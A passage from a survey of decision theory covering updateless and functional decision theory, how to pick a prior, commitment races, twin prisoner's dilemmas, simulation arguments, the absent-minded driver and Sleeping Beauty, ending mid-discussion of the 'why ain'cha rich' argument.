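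It also makes little difference in the bomb case. Under the prior, the worlds in which the predictor was right and the left box is empty are a trillion trillion times as likely as the one the woman is in. Even if she gives them a weight of one in a million, the left box remains the better choice unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁰. She would take the right box only if the weight were so close to zero that she was in practice updating on what she sees.

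## Which prior self, and how much it should know

An updateless agent pays Omega in counterfactual mugging because her prior self thought heads and tails equally likely. A prior self with different credences might tell her to refuse. Let p be the prior self's probability of heads, and suppose that Omega never errs. A policy of paying $100 after tails, which earns $10,000 after heads, is then worth

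p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $100 = $10,100p − $100

This is positive only if p is above 1/101, or just under 1%.

| Prior self's probability of heads | Value of the policy of paying | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $4,950 | Pay |
| 1/20 | $405 | Pay |
| 1/101 | $0 | Either |
| 1/200 | −$49.50 | Refuse |
| 0 | −$100 | Refuse |

The last row is the woman's view once she knows that the coin landed tails. The rows above it could belong to selves who knew less. Suppose that shortly before Omega arrives, a friend phones to say that the coin landed tails, and this friend is right about such things 199 times in 200. Before the call, she would have favoured paying. After it, but before hearing from Omega, she would have put heads at 1/200 and favoured refusing. The updateless rule is to follow her prior self's policy, but it doesn't specify which of these two selves to use.

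### How far back to go

Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to many updateless verdicts, says he doesn't know how to choose which earlier standpoint to defer to. A person could go back to just before she heard some bad news, to her childhood, or to before her birth, when she was a soul waiting to enter a world. The soul would need some initial beliefs. Carlsmith asks whether it would know basic logic, and what probability it would give to being born into a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

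The right prior self to defer to may never have existed. In Omega's game, that self knows what Omega offers but not how the coin landed. The woman heard about the offer only after the toss, so she never knew about the offer without also knowing the result. She has to construct this self by deciding which facts to remove from what she knows now. If she also removes her knowledge that Omega is honest, the resulting self may suspect that he would never have paid the $10,000, and advise her to refuse.

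A much earlier self may also care about things that the decision problem leaves out. In the desert, the hitchhiker wants to be someone who will pay her driver. Carlsmith points out that her self from long before the trip might prefer a policy of never getting into the car, even if the ride is free, because this would discourage her from wandering into deserts in the first place.

Some of what a person learns after childhood corrects her earlier mistakes. Carlsmith imagines someone who grew up in a religion she now rejects and was generally more ignorant then. She might be willing to ignore how a coin landed, since that was luck, but she has no similar reason to ignore her grounds for leaving the religion. An updateless rule that starts from the child's credences ignores both. On Ferrero's account of ordinary decisions, this earlier self would lose her authority as soon as the later self was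 better placed to decide. Carlsmith considers replacing the child with a superintelligent version of her, but then someone has to specify what that version must not know, such as what is in the boxes.

Starting from a very broad prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis, would keep any childhood error from dominating, but Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) explains why it doesn't rescue the rule (UDT is updateless decision theory). Suppose the prior gives a 50% chance each to being born on Earth and in Lizard World, where the lizards reward anyone whose policy is to refuse bets like Omega's. If their reward is worth more than $4,950, the best policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. However much evidence the woman gathers that she lives on Earth, she will go on refusing because of the reward in Lizard World. Agents need broad priors to learn, but a broad prior contains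 many such worlds, and an updateless agent never stops taking them into account.

### A digit of pi

Omega could make the same offer about a distant digit of pi, with odd in place of tails and even in place of heads. Before anyone worked out the digit, the woman would have thought odd and even equally likely, so paying is still the better policy by her credences at that time. But the digit, unlike the coin toss, could not have turned out differently. Carlsmith uses a digit in his version because this makes it harder to justify paying out of concern for one's counterparts in other possible worlds.

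Mathematical uncertainty is also harder to restore. To forget the coin toss, the woman removes the result and whatever she inferred from it. Everything else she knows is compatible with either result, so her prior self can consistently consider both. But the digit follows from the definition of pi and ordinary arithmetic. If she keeps those and supposes that the digit is even, she contradicts herself, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. If she gives up some arithmetic instead, she has no rule for choosing which part.

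Standard probability theory doesn't help here, because it assigns probability 1 to every statement that logic alone can prove. A self with perfectly coherent credences who knew the definition of pi would never have been unsure of the digit. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for agents who are part of their own environment needs an account of "counterpossibles", or logically impossible suppositions. They discuss two attempts, one using graphs of dependencies and the other searching for proofs.

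A prior self who knows no mathematics could not work out her own best policy, although going back to her would spare the woman from choosing what to forget. She would have to multiply $10,000 by one half, compare the result with half of $100, and work out what Omega would predict for each policy. The woman could let her know the arithmetic this requires, but the digit follows from the same arithmetic, so a prior self who thought for long enough would find the digit too.

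She therefore needs a limit on how long the prior self may calculate, and the verdict depends on that limit. A prior self with a few minutes to calculate would not know a distant digit of pi, but she would know the first decimal place, since almost everyone who has heard of pi knows that it begins 3.1. If Omega used the first decimal place, the woman would have to defer to someone more ignorant than she has been since she first learned what pi was, and paying seems much less attractive.

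### Not updating versus learning

Martín Soto describes choosing how much to update as a trade-off. Someone who might one day play the pi game has a reason not to learn the digit, or at least not to let it affect what she does, because she can then hope for the reward. But the calculations that reveal the digit may be useful for other purposes. In general, letting an act depend on information helps the agent fit the act to her circumstances, but it also lets others influence her through that information.

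In Soto's terms, an agent updates on a fact if some of her acts would have been different had the fact been different. By this definition, an agent who updated on nothing would do the same thing whatever happened. Even Wei Dai's updateless agent updates on the colour of the ball it draws, because it states different probabilities after drawing a red one. A person who could learn three facts has eight possible commitments, from updating on all of them to updating on none. Some of these can't be ranked, because a person who ignores only the first fact is neither more nor less updateless than one who ignores only the second.

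The agent can also ignore a fact with some probability, or ignore it until a certain condition holds. But she can't list every fact she might learn, and thinking about which ones to ignore teaches her something about them. She has to choose her commitment without fully knowing what it covers, and she can find out more only by learning some of what she might have wanted to ignore.

Demski imagines that Omega returns every week, forever, to ask an agent for another $100 because the same coin toss landed tails. If it had landed heads, Omega would have brought the agent $10,000 each week that he predicted the agent would have paid after tails. If paying once is a good policy according to the agent's prior, so is paying every week, and an updateless agent therefore never stops paying. Demski expects that many readers who would pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth, after spending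 $10,000 on a world that never existed.

Under Demski's Eventual Learning condition, the agent defers at each moment to a prior self who has seen her evidence up to some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward. Suppose the date is always ten weeks before the present. The woman pays for ten weeks, but in the eleventh she defers to a self who knows the coin landed tails, so she refuses. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, she would keep paying, because the self she deferred to would never have seen the latest toss.

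The delay brings back dynamic inconsistency, since in the first week she would like to bind herself to pay forever. A strict updateless theorist will say that the agent now ignores a good reason to pay. Demski replies that a reason that looks good under the prior is good only if the prior is accurate, and real agents have little reason to trust their starting priors that much. This is a reason to update on evidence about the prior, but it doesn't show that ten weeks is a better delay than ten years.

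### Commitment races

Other agents can make it harmful to wait for a better-informed self. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Suppose a driver gets 0 if only the other swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. If she sees the other driver throw his steering wheel out of the window, her best choice is to swerve. Whoever throws out the wheel first therefore gets 0. If both throw out their wheels before noticing that the other has done so, they both get −10.

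The relevant order depends on what each party knows about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent who can predict that her opponent will commit tomorrow is already in the position of the second driver. She does better if she settles her own policy before thinking about his. According to Kokotajlo, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do it as early as possible. They would all be better off if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing before the others, so they will later defer to a self who knew very little.

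Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with AI systems, which might bind themselves by altering their own code. In one example, two such systems resolve early on to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later they meet, each finds the other's demand excessive, and they go to war. AI systems might avoid this particular mistake, since even people can foresee it, but the pressure to commit early could produce others that nobody has foreseen.

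Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is large. He admits that he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that the resolution didn't bind him. People can rarely bind themselves so thoroughly, and they usually have reputations to protect, which makes threats less attractive.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, proposed that each party avoid simulating the other until it has committed. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that the method could stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Another proposal would suspend every commitment for a fixed period, then let each party confirm or withdraw its own in light of what the others had done, but this could start new races.

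### Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) addresses the case in which the committing self had not thought of some possibility. An open-minded agent does not update on ordinary evidence. When she thinks of a new possibility, she asks what prior she should have had at the start if she had thought of it then. She then follows the policy that is best by that revised prior, among those consistent with what she has already done.

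They apply this to Chicken, with Alice as one driver and a perfect predictor as the other. Alice sees the predictor's move before she makes her own. If her policy is to keep going whatever he does, a normal predictor foresees this and swerves, so she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when he keeps going, he keeps going and she gets −1. Alice therefore plans never to swerve. But then she sees the predictor keep going, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors may be "crazy" and keep going whatever she does.

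Let c be the probability that Alice's revised prior gives to a crazy predictor. Never swerving is worth −10c, and swerving when he keeps going is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above 1/10. If she thinks she should have given the two types equal odds, never swerving is worth −5, so she swerves. If she thinks she should have set c at 1/20, never swerving is worth −0.5, so she keeps going and crashes. An agent who planned never to swerve but then updated on the predictor's move would conclude that he must be crazy, and would swerve. Alice has thought of crazy predictors, but she still ranks policies by how likely such predictors were at the start.

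Open-mindedness also lets other agents exploit Alice. If a normal predictor foresees that Alice will think of crazy predictors when he keeps going, and will then swerve, he keeps going to make her swerve, and she gets −1 instead of 0. A second version of the rule prevents this by refusing any revision that would leave her open to such exploitation. Under this version, Alice never swerves, so her expected payoff at even odds is −5 instead of −1. Macé and colleagues show that in general no rule can be both optimal by the revised prior and immune to exploitation, and they prefer optimality.

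Macé and colleagues, replying to a reader who thought otherwise, argue that revoking a commitment gives up no expected value in the relevant sense, because the agent does what would have been best by the prior she now thinks she should have started with. They call this "an attractive form of deference", in which the committing self recognises that a later self may have thought of more. This deference is much like van Fraassen's trust in a later self, but it covers only which possibilities to consider and how likely they were at the outset. It does not end commitment races, because agents can still try to influence each other by choosing what to bring to each other's attention. A defender can reply that, by her revised prior, Alice would have wanted to know about crazy predictors anyway.

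The proposal assumes there is a method for setting the revised prior. Under one popular principle, reverse Bayesianism, a person who conceives of something new should keep the ratios between her old credences. The principle has critics, and it would not help Alice even if it were correct, because it does not determine how much probability to give the new possibility. Her choice depends entirely on whether that probability is above 1/10.

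The proposal must also clearly distinguish conceiving of a possibility from receiving evidence for it. Many philosophers hold that ordinary Bayesian theory cannot describe how an agent conceives of a new possibility, because it would need a catch-all hypothesis such as "something I have not thought of". De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the ordinary theory can describe this. If so, an open-minded agent may need a further reason to let new ideas change her prior while keeping new evidence out of it.

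### Bargaining between candidate priors

A person can also be unsure which of several priors is the right one for her to use. Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, proposes that the candidates bargain. In the motivating example, people are about to build a superintelligent machine and think it equally likely that what they truly value is puppies or rainbows. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The machine will find out which they value within seconds. The expected values of its policies depend on whether each set of values concerns only the world in which it is correct, or also what the machine would have done in the other world:

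| Policy | Values concern one world | Values concern both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |

In the last column, an updateless machine makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies, because rainbows are easier to produce. Demski's rule avoids this as follows:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses, here "puppies" and "rainbows".
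2. Work out what each hypothesis would get from an ordinary machine that updates on its evidence. This is the fallback if they can't agree.
3. Among the policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than the fallback, choose the one with the largest product of gains.

For example, the rule ranks a policy that gains 10 for each hypothesis (a product of 100) above one that gains 25 for one and 3 for the other (a product of 75). In the puppy case, the fallback gives 90 to the puppy hypothesis and 100 to the rainbow hypothesis. Always making rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing, so the rule excludes it. No other policy improves on the fallback for both hypotheses, so people get whichever they value.

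One reader objected that if which world is actual doesn't matter under either hypothesis, the machine should make rainbows. Demski answers that people want it to serve their true values, not a weighted mixture of their guesses. But the rule guarantees only that they do no worse than with a machine that updates. If they value rainbows, a machine that always made rainbows would have given them 200 instead of 100.

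The rule also has trouble if one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so the product of gains is never above zero, and the rule scores a policy that helps every other hypothesis the same as the fallback. Demski thinks a very broad prior would contain many such pairs.

In counterfactual mugging, this rule's verdict again depends on whether heads and tails count as separate hypotheses. If they do, the rule requires the woman to refuse, whereas Demski's test for conflicting decisions only allowed her to refuse.

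## Acting with copies and with selves one cannot remember

Someone who defers to a prior self has to imagine what that self would advise, but a copy is a real agent who faces the same choice and will make it the same way. If she can rely on her copy to choose as she does, she may do better by choosing as though for both of them.

The clearest example is a prisoner's dilemma between exact twins. Suppose the agent is a deterministic computer program, so its starting state and inputs determine everything it does. Someone copies it and puts the two copies in identical simulated rooms, too far apart for either to affect the other. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or keep $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about the money it receives.

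| | Twin sends | Twin keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Send | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Keep | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place. If p is the agent's credence that its twin sends the money, then under CDT sending is worth p × $1,000,000 and keeping is worth $1,000 more. Two followers of CDT therefore both keep, and get $1,000 each. EDT uses credences conditional on the act, and a copy that sends can be certain that its twin does too. Sending is then worth $1,000,000 and keeping $1,000, so two followers of EDT both send and get $1,000,000 each.

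### Choosing what a procedure returns

Functional decision theory (FDT), the rule that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, also recommends sending. Its follower thinks of her decision as the output of a procedure, which takes in a situation and returns an act. She asks what would happen if the procedure returned each act everywhere it runs:

1. She draws up a model of the world in which the procedure's output is a separate item. Arrows lead from it to whatever depends on it, such as her own movements, a twin's movements or a predictor's forecast.
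2. For each act, she sets the output to that act, leaves alone everything that does not depend on it, and works out the expected utility.
3. She performs the act with the highest value.

In symbols, with "do" marking an outside intervention,

value of A = Σ P(O | do(procedure returns A)) × U(O)

CDT also evaluates acts by intervention, but it intervenes on what one body does, so the twin's act stays the same. FDT intervenes on the output that both bodies follow, so setting it to "send" makes both twins send, and each gets $1,000,000. EDT doesn't intervene, and treats the act as evidence about anything correlated with it. Because FDT intervenes instead, it recommends smoking in the lesion case, where the lesion does not depend on the procedure's output, and refusing to pay when the termite letter arrives.

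The difficulty is the same as with the digit of pi. A deterministic program returns only one act for a given input, so it is impossible for it to have returned the other. If both twins have kept the money, one observer might tell a twin, "If you had sent it, your twin would have too, and you would have a million." Another might say, "If you had sent it, your twin would still have kept his, and you would have nothing." The program provably returns "keep" in this situation, so supposing that it returned "send" creates a contradiction, from which both remarks follow in standard logic. To use FDT, one needs an account on which the first remark is true and the second false, and no such account is generally accepted. A user of CDT can avoid the contradiction by supposing that one of the computers malfunctions.

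### Control and correlation

Joe Carlsmith finds this the most convincing case against CDT. He gives each twin a whiteboard. If one twin wants a certain sentence to appear on the other's board, it can just write the sentence on its own board. It could not make the boards differ, even if offered ten million dollars to do so. Carlsmith concludes that an agent can control things it has no causal contact with. The argument for sending the money is as good after the copying as before it, so it does not depend on what the agent would have liked to commit to.

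He also shares the evidentialists' complaint about CDT's sums, since an agent that sends the money knows it will get a full million.

Carlsmith accepts that this kind of control is strange, since each twin controls the other equally and the control seems to extend to the past. If someone made the copy on Monday and the twins choose on Friday, their choice settles what the copy's program was always going to do. The choice does not change what happened on Monday, but in a deterministic world nobody changes the future either, and people still count as deciding what they will do. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who regards free choice as compatible with determinism should be willing to say both that people decide what they will do and that the twins' choice settles what the program was always going to do.

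The usual reply is that correlation isn't control. Two thermometers in the same room agree without either controlling the other, and the twins likewise agree because they have a common origin. Carlsmith answers that an agent who imagines sending while its twin keeps is imagining something that cannot happen. This is true, but if the program returns "keep", the outcome in which both twins send can't happen either. So impossibility alone does not explain why the agent should ignore only the mismatched outcomes.

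Before it finishes deliberating, the agent knows that the mismatched outcomes won't occur, but not which of the two matching ones will. This is a good reason to compare a million with a thousand, and the one a follower of EDT would give. It doesn't require the agent to have control in any further sense. A causal theorist who calls the link a "correlation" still has to explain why the agent should give weight to outcomes it knows won't happen. Kment's combined rule also excludes those outcomes in this case, because the agent is certain that earlier facts determine its act.

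Nate Soares thinks the strangeness comes from assuming that "you" must refer to one of the two bodies. He holds that if two copies have the same thoughts and observations, there is no further fact about which one is you. You are both of them, so it is no surprise that both move when you act. They become different people only once they observe different things.

Few people have exact copies, so Soares distinguishes the whole person from the decision procedure, a much smaller part of the person that others may share. Suppose two strangers must each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching a hare alone. They notice that the stag is better for both, do the same short calculation and hunt the stag. Soares would say that the shared calculation controls what both of them do, but neither stranger controls the other. If they instead each had to draw a picture that would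 make a child laugh, with a bonus for matching, their pictures would probably differ, because the choice of picture depends on far more of each person.

For the same reason, he denies that he personally controls the past. A predictor who works out what his decision procedure returns is running that procedure. The procedure can affect what happens after each run, including how the predictor fills the boxes, but nothing before the first time anyone ran it. Carlsmith would still feel that he controlled a distant creature with the same procedure, though he suspects that part of this disagreement is about wording, and both of them would send the money.

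### Imperfect copies

Real copies would differ in small ways. Suppose there is a probability r that the twin reaches its decision by the same calculation as the agent, so that their acts match. Otherwise it acts independently and sends with probability s. Then:

- send: [r + (1 − r)s] × $1,000,000
- keep: (1 − r)s × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Sending is better if r exceeds 0.001, whatever s is. Soares recommends splitting problems this way, into a case where the predictor reasoned accurately and a case where he didn't. Neal reports an equivalent threshold from David Lewis, on which EDT favours sending if the agent's act predicts the other's with average reliability above 50.05%.

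Some differences between copies weaken the correlation between their choices more than others. Carlsmith expects the correlation to survive if one twin has a blue hat and the other a red one. He would cooperate even with a copy with altered values, provided that their choices remained closely enough linked and both gained enough. A light that shows that the other twin has already chosen can weaken the correlation more, because some people who would have sent the money with the light off would keep it with the light on, thinking they could no longer affect the other twin's choice.

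Carlsmith also feels less control over imperfect copies. An exact twin would match even his whims, but slightly different twins who tried out choices for fun would soon choose differently. He thinks such twins should still cooperate if they think alike when real money is at stake.

One might apply Eells's "metatickle" argument here and say that an agent who knows her own inclinations learns nothing more about her twin from her choice. Ahmed replies, in a passage Neal quotes, that two people may share a way of deliberating, and that neither can know its result until it is finished. Until she decides, either decision would be evidence of what the twin does.

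### When two procedures are the same

EDT can handle imperfect copies with conditional credences alone. FDT has to say whether the other agent runs the *same* procedure, and this is an unsolved problem. Each of the obvious tests has a flaw:

- If the code must be identical, the agent will cooperate only with exact duplicates. A copy with one irrelevant comment added to its program would not count.
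- If the outputs must match for every possible input, a twin with an odd taste in music is a different procedure, even though this has no effect on the choice about the money.
- If the outputs need only match in the present problem, a machine that always sends counts as a copy of anyone who sends. But it would send whatever the agent did, so she could safely keep her thousand.

One can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who concludes that agents like her cooperate, and then cooperates regardless of what the other party would do, gives a shrewd opponent good reason to keep his money.

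Which procedure a physical object runs may not even be a plain fact. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. It may be computing the wrong answers, or the right ones in a notation where the minus sign means "positive". Its physical workings are the same in both cases, and MacAskill thinks the difference depends on how people use and interpret it. He finds it hard to believe that what a person should do could depend on that. A defender of FDT can answer that a rough notion of similarity is enough when r needs to exceed only 0.001, though the notion must still exclude the lesion and the machine that always sends.

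EDT has the opposite problem of counting links that seem far too weak to matter. Carlsmith describes reading about prison camps in the First World War and hoping that the guards were kind. If his kindness is very slight evidence about theirs, EDT gives him a very slight reason to be kinder today.

### A forecast about everyone

Neal thinks most real prisoner's dilemmas are unlike Newcomb's problem because nobody makes a prediction about the individual. To show this, he describes an impersonal version in which the predictor puts the million in everyone's box if most people in some population would take one box, and in nobody's otherwise. A participant learns only that one-boxers make up either R or 1 − R of the population. If she thinks these equally likely and considers herself typical, then on taking one box she assigns probability R to being in the majority, and so to the box being full.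 With R at 80%, EDT values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000.

Yet in any one population, those who take both boxes always end up $1,000 richer than those who take one, because either everyone's opaque box is full or everyone's is empty. One-boxers can't defend their choice here by saying it makes them richer, and Neal concludes that they should take both.

He makes a similar argument about two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who face the twins' payoffs. If Alice cooperates, she should become more confident that people like her cooperate, and so that Sue will. Under EDT, she should cooperate unless she already knows a great deal about such people, roughly as much as she would learn from watching 1,000 of them split evenly between cooperating and not. But Sue's choice predicts Alice's no better than it predicts any other embezzler's. Among embezzlers paired at random from one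 population, those who cooperate end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who don't.

A follower of EDT can reply that Alice doesn't know which population she belongs to. Across many populations, some mostly cooperative and some not, cooperators would usually meet cooperators and do much better than defectors. Neal grants this but points out that Alice can't choose her population. His point repeats the causal theorist's original argument, so the impersonal case is unlikely to persuade anyone who already rejected that argument. The case does show that a one-boxer's appeal to wealth depends on which people she compares.

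Neal's voting example is a more direct objection to EDT. A conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people support the conservative. She thinks her decision whether to vote is evidence of whether other conscientious people will vote, but not of whether anyone else will. EDT may then imply that she should stay at home, even if voting were no burden to her, because her voting would be evidence of higher turnout among her opponents.

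None of this applies to exact twins. A copy's choice predicts what one particular agent will do, and in a population where everyone is paired with an exact twin, no cooperator meets a defector.

### Perhaps one is the simulation

If a predictor works by running a copy of the chooser, the chooser may not know which of the two she is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, uses this to defend taking one box without appealing to backward causation. He imagines someone who counts the letters in names from a childhood memory and takes one box if the total is odd. A predictor who can forecast this choice could forecast anything else about her. Aaronson therefore counts the predictor's model as a second copy of her, with the same thoughts and the same doubts about which copy it is. If she is the copy, taking one box *causes* the predictor to fill the real box.

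Neal works out the causal values. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is the real chooser or the simulated one, and in both cases wants the real chooser to have the money. Taking one box loses $1,000 if she is real and gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated, so it comes out ahead by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT would still favour one box if her credence that she was the simulation were only slightly above one in 1,001.

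Carlsmith objects that this depends on what the simulated chooser cares about. If she cares only about herself, and the predictor will switch her off after she chooses, the contents of the boxes don't matter to her. Then only the possibility that she is real matters to her choice, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent, because she can never be sure that she isn't the real chooser, and because people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to plan for her future. But a person can care about her future self without caring about a duplicate who outlives her.

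The twin case strengthens Carlsmith's objection. An agent who has no idea which twin it is still knows that it gets $1,000 more by keeping the money, whichever twin it is and whatever the other does. So uncertainty about its identity doesn't make a selfish follower of CDT send the money. If the twins wear hats of different colours, there is no such uncertainty.

Carlsmith adds that a predictor might use genes or observations of similar people, and that worry about being a simulation isn't his reason for taking one box. Neal accepts that such predictors are possible but thinks they could be only moderately accurate, and he takes both boxes against them. He argues that near-perfect accuracy requires simulating a person's thoughts in detail, since her choice might depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. If he is right, CDT and EDT agree in the cases where taking one box seems most obviously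 correct, so those cases can't favour EDT over CDT.

One of Aaronson's readers identified a gap in this argument. The predictor has to forecast only which boxes someone takes, and that choice may involve only a small part of her brain. Once Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor could check whether the chooser knew and accepted it. Aaronson had answered that she *could* base her choice on anything she liked, but most people facing a million dollars would not. A predictor who modelled only the simple procedure Soares describes might predict their choices very accurately without creating anyone who could wonder whether she was real.

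Neal also considers a predictor who runs three imperfect simulations and goes by the majority. The best plan is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. If one simulated chooser deviates, the other two usually outvote her, but a real chooser who deviates gains $1,000. Neal takes this tiny gain to refute the idea that the copies are a single person who must make a single choice, since they settle on the same probability and may still act differently.

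### The absent-minded driver

A person can also share a decision with herself at another time. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard example in 1997. A driver's route home has two exits that look alike, and at the second he will not remember whether he has passed the first. The first exit leads to a frightening road, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he continues past both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1.

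He can't plan to do different things at the two exits, but he can plan to continue with some probability p at each. The plan is worth

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

Now he sees an exit. On this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so his credence that this is the first should be 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Suppose he keeps that credence and chooses a new probability for this exit and any exit still to come. Its value is

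0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

which is highest when p is 1/3. Switching seems to raise his prospects from 1.6 to 1.8, although he has learned nothing he did not expect to learn. But if he switched at every exit, his trips would be worth an average of only 1.

The calculation is wrong because the credence of 0.6 assumes that he continued with probability 2/3 at any earlier exit. If he is at the second exit and reasons the same way at both, he continued with probability 1/3 at the first.

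Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry proposed that the driver should choose only for the exit in front of him and treat what he does at the other as given. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, set out the result. If he uses 2/3 at the other exit, the values are:

- continue: 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6
- leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

The driver has no reason to depart from the plan. If he expected to continue more often than planned, leaving would look better, and if he expected to continue less often, continuing would. Schwarz shows that CDT gives the same answer if the driver can randomise.

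Choosing one exit at a time can also leave the driver with less than he could have got. Suppose instead that the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 4. A driver who is sure that he leaves at every exit concludes that he is at the first. If he continued, he would leave at the second and get 0, so he leaves now and gets 1. Changing his choice at one exit alone can't improve on this, but continuing at both would have earned him 4. He needs either a rule for picking the best equilibrium, like the one Arntzenius adds to CDT, or some way of choosing for both exits together.

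Milano and Perea let the driver choose for both, but have him update on seeing an exit in a way that depends on the probability he chooses. He sees two exits on a trip that gets past the first, and only one on a trip that ends on the frightening road. When he sees an exit, he therefore gives the longer trips double weight:

value of p = [2p² × 1 + 2p(1 − p) × 4] / (1 + p)

This is highest when p is about 0.53, a value Schwarz had also reached by combining EDT with this way of updating. A driver who uses that value from the start can expect about 1.28, slightly less than under the original plan. Milano and Perea don't regard the change as inconsistent, because the driver has learned that he is not already on the frightening road.

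They also prove that only a driver who updates in this way is safe from a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Their proof assumes that he counts only the bet in front of him, because he has no control over the one at the other exit. But their answer of 0.53 assumes that his choice of p covers both exits.

A driver who thought about bets in the same way could accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose he continues at each exit with probability 2/3. Before the trip, he accepts a bet that loses 6 if he gets past the first exit and wins 13 if he doesn't. At each exit he reaches, he is offered a bet that wins 2 if he gets past the first exit and loses 14 if he doesn't. When he is at an exit, his credence that he gets past the first one is 0.8. If he counts only the bet in front of him, it is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 14 = −1.2, and he refuses. If he counts both bets he would take if he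 gets past the first exit, the offer is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 14 = 0.4, and he accepts. He then loses 2 in total if he gets past the first exit and 1 if he doesn't.

### Pooling the choice or updating separately

Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory avoids this loss by dropping the update. An agent identifies every decision linked to her own, such as those of copies or of selves she can't remember, and acts as if she controlled them all. She weights the possible worlds by their ordinary probabilities, without asking which of the linked selves she is. The absent-minded driver maximises 4p − 3p², so he continues with probability 2/3. With the altered payoffs, he drives on to the motel.

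The difference from updating is easiest to see in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of each waking. Each time, they offer her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Many philosophers think that on waking she should be two-thirds confident of tails, because tails leads to twice as many wakings. If she wants as much money in total as possible, the most she should pay is:

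| Rule | Credence in tails | Purchases she counts after tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with updating | 2/3 | One | 67 cents |
| EDT with updating | 2/3 | Two | 80 cents |
| EDT without updating | 1/2 | Two | 67 cents |
| Armstrong's rule | 1/2 (the coin's chance) | Two | 67 cents |

A follower of EDT who updates seems to count the second waking twice, once in her credence and once in her winnings. She buys every ticket at 75 cents. She gains 50 cents in total after tails and loses 75 cents after heads, so she loses 12.5 cents on average.

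Armstrong's verdict also depends on what the woman values. If she cared about her average gain per waking instead of the total, she would pay at most 50 cents. People who disagree about the right credence on waking may therefore, in practice, disagree only about what to value. But someone who wonders which day it is wants a belief as well as a betting strategy, and Armstrong's theory doesn't supply that belief. The theory also relies on knowing which decisions are linked, so, like FDT, it needs a way to tell when two procedures match.

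DiGiovanni defends EDT with updating. He argues that credences about one's place in the world should be based on evidence and epistemic principles, and that a bad betting record is no reason to change them. As with dynamic consistency, he denies that a self who has since updated must defer to the plan that looked best beforehand. The woman who wakes should use the credences she has then. If her choice is evidence that she also buys a ticket at another waking, she should count both purchases.

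This defence is harder to accept here than for the hitchhiker, who can see that she has reached town. The sleeper knew on Sunday exactly what each waking would be like, and all her waking selves have the same evidence and want the same total. DiGiovanni can reply that she knew what day it was on Sunday but doesn't when she wakes. On Sunday she should still pay up to 12.5 cents to have someone keep the ticket seller away, and if nobody does, she should buy the tickets when she wakes.

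## Testing the rules by results and by self-modification

People who take one box usually end up rich, and defenders of EDT have long taunted two-boxers with the question "why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis, a two-boxer, reported the taunt in 1981. He looked for a case where causal theorists could taunt defenders of EDT in the same way and concluded that there was none.

Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that an argument based on the taunt can't simply appeal to the higher expected return on taking one box, because "expected return" in this sense is an act's value under EDT, which causal theorists reject as a guide to choice. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT leave Newcomb's problem richer, on average, than followers of CDT, and the proposed explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not.

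### Whether the rich had better opportunities

Arntzenius dismisses the argument because people who would take only one box even in transparent Newcomb also tend to get rich, and he calls these people "insane", as Greene (2018) notes in *Success-First Decision Theories*. Arntzenius also thinks that his baseball betting example turns the argument against EDT, because people who follow EDT always bet on the Red Sox and lose money.

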